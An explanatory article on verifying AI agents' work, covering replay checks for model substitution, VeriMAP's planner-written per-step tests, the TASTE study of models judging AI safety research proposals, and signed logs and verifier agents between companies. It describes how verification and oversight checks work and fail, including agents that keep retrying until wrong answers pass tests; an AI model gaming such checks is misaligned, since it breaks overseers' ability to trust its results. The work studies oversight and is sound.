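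### Rerunning a small part of the work

A customer may also doubt that an agent used the promised model, since the agent's owner could save money by substituting a cheaper one. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes checking this by running the declared model again. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. With the same settings, software and hardware, the same model produces the same tokens every time. A checker can therefore give its own copy of the model the prompt and the first part of the answer, generate the next 50 tokens, and see whether they match those in the agent's answer.

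In the experiment, generating a 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds and regenerating its last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about 8% as long. Checking is faster because the checker already has the earlier tokens, and a model reads tokens much faster than it generates them one after another.

If someone has changed only part of the answer, the checker has to find the right part. Suppose the answer has k segments, f of which are false, and each of q checkers independently picks r segments at random. The chance that at least one checker finds a false segment is

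1 − (C(k − f, r) / C(k, r))^q,

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. With 20 segments, two of them false, ten checkers who test one segment each will catch the change with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they test two each, this rises to 88%. But they are then regenerating 20 segments between them, as many as there are in the whole answer. A single checker who regenerated everything would produce no more tokens and would always find the change.

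Spot checks save much more when the whole answer came from the wrong model, because almost any segment will then reveal it. Suppose using a cheaper model saves the agent's owner 1 dollar per answer and getting caught costs 20 dollars. If the customer checks a random one in ten answers, the expected penalty is 2 dollars, so cheating loses money on average. Each check takes about 8% as long as producing the answer, so checking one answer in ten adds only 0.8% to the computing time. The customer has to keep checking even after finding nothing for months, like the journal that commits to investigating a fixed share of papers.

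The method needs both agents to use identical equipment. When Chong and colleagues generated an answer on one type of Nvidia graphics chip and checked it on another, the check failed because the chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest agent would have looked like a cheat. The checker also needs a copy of the model, which companies that sell access to their models do not usually provide. Chong and colleagues tested the idea with an openly available model on a single chip and simulated the choice of segments, so their test is still far from a working network of agents. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative, can show which model produced an answer without rerunning the model, but Basu notes that they take minutes per query.

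Even a perfect match does not show that the answer is true. If the declared model made up the Friday deadline, rerunning it under the same conditions will produce the same deadline.

### A test for every step

To find out whether an answer is right, a checker has to test the answer itself. Proof checkers do this for formal mathematics, but for most other work someone has to write the test first. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which a planning agent divides a task into steps and writes tests for each one. Some tests are short programs, and others are plain English instructions for another model to apply. A cheaper model then carries out the steps. If its result fails any test, the model receives details of the failure and tries again. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan.

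One of the tasks was to say whether there is a real number x that never solves this equation, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0.

Collecting the terms that contain a gives

a(x⁴ − 3x² − 4) + (x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) = 0.

For most values of x, one can solve this for a, so x is a solution for that a. This is impossible only if the first bracket is zero, which happens when x is 2 or −2. It is tempting to stop there and give both numbers as the answer, but −2 is wrong. Here are two tests that a planner might write:

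- **Is the first bracket zero?** It is zero for both numbers, so both pass and the test misses the error.
- **Is the whole equation false whatever a is?** Putting in 2 gives 16 = 0, which is never true, so 2 passes. Putting in −2 gives 0 = 0, which is always true, so −2 fails and the test catches the error.

Xu and colleagues observed both outcomes. A general-purpose checking agent, which saw only the result of the previous step, accepted −2. VeriMAP's planner had supplied more of the earlier working and a test program. The program rejected −2, and the agent then found the right answer.

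The table below shows accuracy on three of the five sets of tasks. The teams used two models that are now old, GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the steps.

| Tasks | GPT-4.1 alone | Team without checks | Team with general checker | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Hard programming tasks | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
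| Competition mathematics | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Specific tests helped a great deal in programming and mathematics, where the planner could write most of them as programs. They typically added about a tenth of a cent to the cost of a task. But in competition mathematics, a team with good tests solved only about two more problems in 500 than GPT-4.1 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner instead, VeriMAP scored 64.6% on the news questions, compared with 84.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

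Passing the tests was also weak evidence that an answer was right. In competition mathematics, about 55% of tasks ended in a wrong answer that had passed, so a passing answer was more likely to be wrong than right. A planner that misunderstands a problem will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding. Retrying also selects for errors that the tests cannot detect, because the agent keeps going until something passes. On the programming tasks, VeriMAP accepted wrong answers on 23% of tasks, compared with 72% for the general checker. However, it rejected correct work on 22% of tasks, which the general checker never did.

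### Judging work that nobody can test

No program can test whether a research project is worth starting. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether AI models can judge proposals for research on reducing the risks from AI. An older Claude model wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions, and ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

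The scoring was slow, taking about 90 hours in total at the planned pace of half an hour per researcher per question. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched that of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Sometimes one of the researchers had misread the proposal, but they also disagreed about which techniques would work and how much novelty mattered.

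Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 clearest pairs of proposals, in which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. To estimate how well other experts would do, they compared these researchers' preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The other researchers agreed with 77% of the preferences, or 83% by a stricter measure that covered only 50 of the pairs.

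The best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the worst with about 41%. Even the 60% might be luck, because if all 19 had tossed a coin for every pair, the best would have scored about 60% on average. The strongest evidence that Fable 5 has some ability is that it improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and by just as much when it scored the proposals one at a time.

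The models had some biases that developers might be able to correct. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%.

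Models that are good at other work may still be poor judges of research. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance (50%), although both were among the leading models on general tests of agent ability. Such scores give no reason to rely on a model's judgement. A panel of these models would probably not do much better, since different models often make the same mistakes.

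The models may also sometimes be right when the experts are wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so the test measures agreement with researchers from a fairly small field. But a company that wants an AI judge to stand in for its experts needs at least this agreement, and for now it would have to keep paying the experts.

### Who pays when agents have different owners

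If one company owns all the agents, it pays for both the checks and the mistakes, so it has good reason to check whenever a check costs less than the expected loss. This is no longer true when an agent relies on another company's agent. Suppose a supplier's agent answers a question about a tax rule for 50 customers. The answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer would cost each customer 100 dollars, so each customer's expected loss is 2 dollars. If a check costs 3 dollars, no customer will pay for one, although their combined expected loss is 100 dollars.

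The supplier could check the answer once, at a cost of 6 cents per customer. Customers would pay 6 cents more for a checked answer, but they need to be able to tell it from an unchecked one. Otherwise, a supplier could skip the check, charge the same price, and keep the 3 dollars it saved.

Signed records could solve part of this problem. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving every agent credentials that identify its owner or developer, its model version and its main training data. When one agent asked another a question, a shared log would record the exact question and its purpose. The other agent would sign its answer, list its sources and explain how it had weighed them. If two trustworthy agents disagreed, a third could examine both logs and decide between their answers. It would log its reasoning too.

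Marchal and colleagues build on some tools that already exist, but in March 2026 the parts that would let agents hold each other to account were still proposals:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Watermarks that identify AI-made content, such as Google's SynthID | Exists |
| A technical standard for signed records of where content came from (C2PA) | Exists |
| Common formats for agents' use of tools and data (MCP) and for their payments (AP2) | Exists |
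| Credentials that every agent would carry | Proposed |
| Shared logs of questions and answers between agents | Proposed |
| Verifier agents that settle disputes | Proposed |

Basu's system issues receipts, but it would need a change before customers could use it to check a supplier. The same secret key signs and verifies receipts, so a customer who could verify the supplier's receipts could also forge them. Ordinary digital signatures avoid this by signing with a private key and verifying with a public one.

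Even with good signatures, the arrangement works better for some checks than others. A receipt can show that the supplier's agent opened the current tax page. If the supplier promises that a second agent has reviewed a research plan, the log can show that a review took place but not that it was good. A verifier agent would have the same difficulty, and if the supplier chose and paid for it, the verifier's owner would have a reason to make it lenient. If customers had to pay instead, each could wait for another to start a dispute.

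Logs also create a privacy risk. Marchal and colleagues warn that records of who wrote what, and on whose authority, could aid surveillance. A company may not want a supplier to keep a permanent record of every question its agents ask, particularly if the supplier also works for its competitors.

Agents also need reliable sources to check against. Marchal and colleagues want public and private investment in the people who maintain these sources, such as librarians, editors and academics. They also want this investment to support "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted facts that libraries, universities and cultural organisations would look after. If the collections were open to everyone, every company with AI agents would benefit, including those that had paid nothing towards the vetting.
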